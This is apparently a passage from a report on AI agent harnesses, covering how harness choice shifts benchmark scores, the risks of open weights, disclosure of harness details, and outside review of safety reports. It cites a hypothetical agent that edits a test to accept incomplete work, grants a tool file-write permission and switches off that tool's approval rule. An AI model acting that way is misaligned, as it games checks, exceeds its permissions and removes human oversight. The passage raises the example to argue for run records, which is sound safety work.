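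Both sides could be right about different tasks. On bug repair, which developers have worked on for years, most current harnesses score about the same. In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, models did far better once they could edit their own harness. The games may be the better comparison for dangerous tasks that few people have tried to build a good harness for. Agents that improve their own harnesses also make any overhang easier to find.

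Gains from a harness can be harder to control than gains from a new model, even if the next model brings a larger gain than any harness. A developer can test a new model before releasing it, but an outsider can put a released model in a better harness without anyone testing the combination. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and others can train the model further. Reasoning models have shown that further training can bring out a lot of ability, so OpenAI's framework suggests including fine-tuning in the tests if the weights will be public.

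### Should every score come with its harness?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers can't use agents' scores to compare models unless they know the harness. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A reader who didn't know the harness could easily attribute such a gain to a better model.

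Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison: running every model in the same harness, or running every model in several harnesses and reporting how much the model and the harness each matter. For safety testing, a fixed harness helps testers track whether new models are becoming more capable. But it may suit some models badly, so testers also need the best harness they can find for each model.

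Gertler and colleagues propose a versioned record of the model, the harness and any changes during a run. They give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval rule for that tool. A record of all three steps would reveal the full loss of control, which any single step might not. They recommend a short list of required fields with optional additions, because too much detail would make systems hard to compare. The AI laws they discuss, in the EU, Colorado and South Korea, contain relevant provisions but don't prescribe a common record.

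Even basic details can be hard to find. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores twelve papers instead of the planned fifteen, partly because of file-conversion errors. Some code repositories described a Docker container, which packages the software for a test, without identifying its exact version, so a later researcher might run the same test with different software and get a different score.

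Publishing everything about a harness could give away a valuable trade secret, and if the harness makes a model better at hacking, it would also help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to withhold information from their safety reports to protect intellectual property or public safety.

Outside review can reduce this conflict. Anthropic's current policy requires it when a risk report covers models above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important safety information. The company must then give a nearly complete report to at least one outside reviewer. Reviewers can publish their criticism but not the confidential details. Developers could handle harnesses the same way by publishing a short record with each score and giving reviewers the full code.
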